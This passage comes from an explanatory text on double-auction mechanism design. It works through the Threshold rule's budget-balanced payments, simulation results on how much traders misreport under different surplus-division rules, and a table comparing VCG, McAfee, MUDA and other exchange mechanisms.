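| B | 8 | 5.33 | 6.50 |
| C | 4 | 1.33 | 3.50 |
| D | 20 | 17.33 | 13.50 |
| E | 8 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| F | 4 | 1.33 | 3.50 |

As with core-selecting payments, the most a trader can gain by lying is the gap between their VCG profit and their actual profit. These gaps always add up to the VCG deficit, which is 16 here, so a balanced rule can only shift them from one trader to another. Parkes and colleagues prove that the Threshold rule makes the largest gap as small as possible. The single price leaves a gap of 6.50 for D and only 0.50 for C. The Threshold rule reduces D's gap to 2.67 by taking money from the small traders. C then pays 13.67 for its unit, almost its full value of 15 and more than any clearing price.

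The same rule works for the two-item market in which P buys one item from X and one from Y. The VCG profits were 4 for P, 7 for X and 4 for Y, but the gains from trade were only 7. Each trader gives up 2.67, so P pays 10.67 instead of 8, X receives 6.33 instead of 9 and Y receives 4.33 instead of 7.

Parkes and colleagues compared several rules for dividing the gains. They simulated exchanges with up to 20 traders and 50 items, in which every trader understated values and overstated costs by the same percentage. For each rule, they looked for the percentage that traders would settle on.

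| How the rule divides the gains | Typical misreporting | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays or receives their own bid | 48% | 58% |
| Equal shares | 46% | 62% |
| In proportion to VCG profits | 32% | 78% |
| Threshold rule | 22% | 86% |
| Full VCG profits for those with the largest, nothing for the rest | 18% | 88% |

The last rule did slightly better than the Threshold rule, but Parkes and colleagues expect it to be less reliable in practice. A small change in a bid can decide whether a trader gets the whole VCG profit or nothing, and under some conditions a trader who would get nothing can claim the full profit by exaggerating. The simulations are also quite simple, since traders couldn't shade some bids more than others or react to what they knew about a particular market.

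### The mechanisms side by side

The table compares these mechanisms with plain VCG and uniform pricing. It also includes the competitive pivot mechanism that Le and colleagues proposed in 2026, which limits the deficit but doesn't remove it. That mechanism makes taking part worthwhile only on average, whereas an honest trader never loses by taking part in the others.

| Mechanism | Units per trader | Truthful | Efficient | Deficit-free | Prices |
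|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | several, or packages | yes | yes | no | separate for each trader |
| Competitive pivot | one | yes | yes | no, but the deficit has a limit | separate for each trader |
| Uniform price | several | no, though the incentive to lie fades in large markets | only if bids are honest | yes, always balanced | one |
| McAfee | one | yes | loses at most the least valuable trade | yes, may leave a surplus | one for each side, or one for everybody |
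| Single price with a lottery | one | yes | loses at most one trade, chosen partly by chance | yes, always balanced | one |
| VCG with a fixed fee | one | yes | loses trades worth less than the fee | on average | one for each side |
| MUDA, lottery version | several | yes | nearly, in large markets | yes, always balanced | one for each half of the market |
| MUDA, Vickrey version | several | yes | nearly, in large markets | yes, may leave a surplus | one for each half, plus separate fees |
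| Double clock auction | several | yes | nearly, in large markets | yes, may leave a surplus | one for the side that wants less, separate for the other |
| σ-VCG | any amount | yes | everyone trades slightly too little | yes, if the tax is high enough | separate for each trader |
| Threshold rule | several, or packages | no | only if bids are honest | yes, always balanced | separate for each trader |
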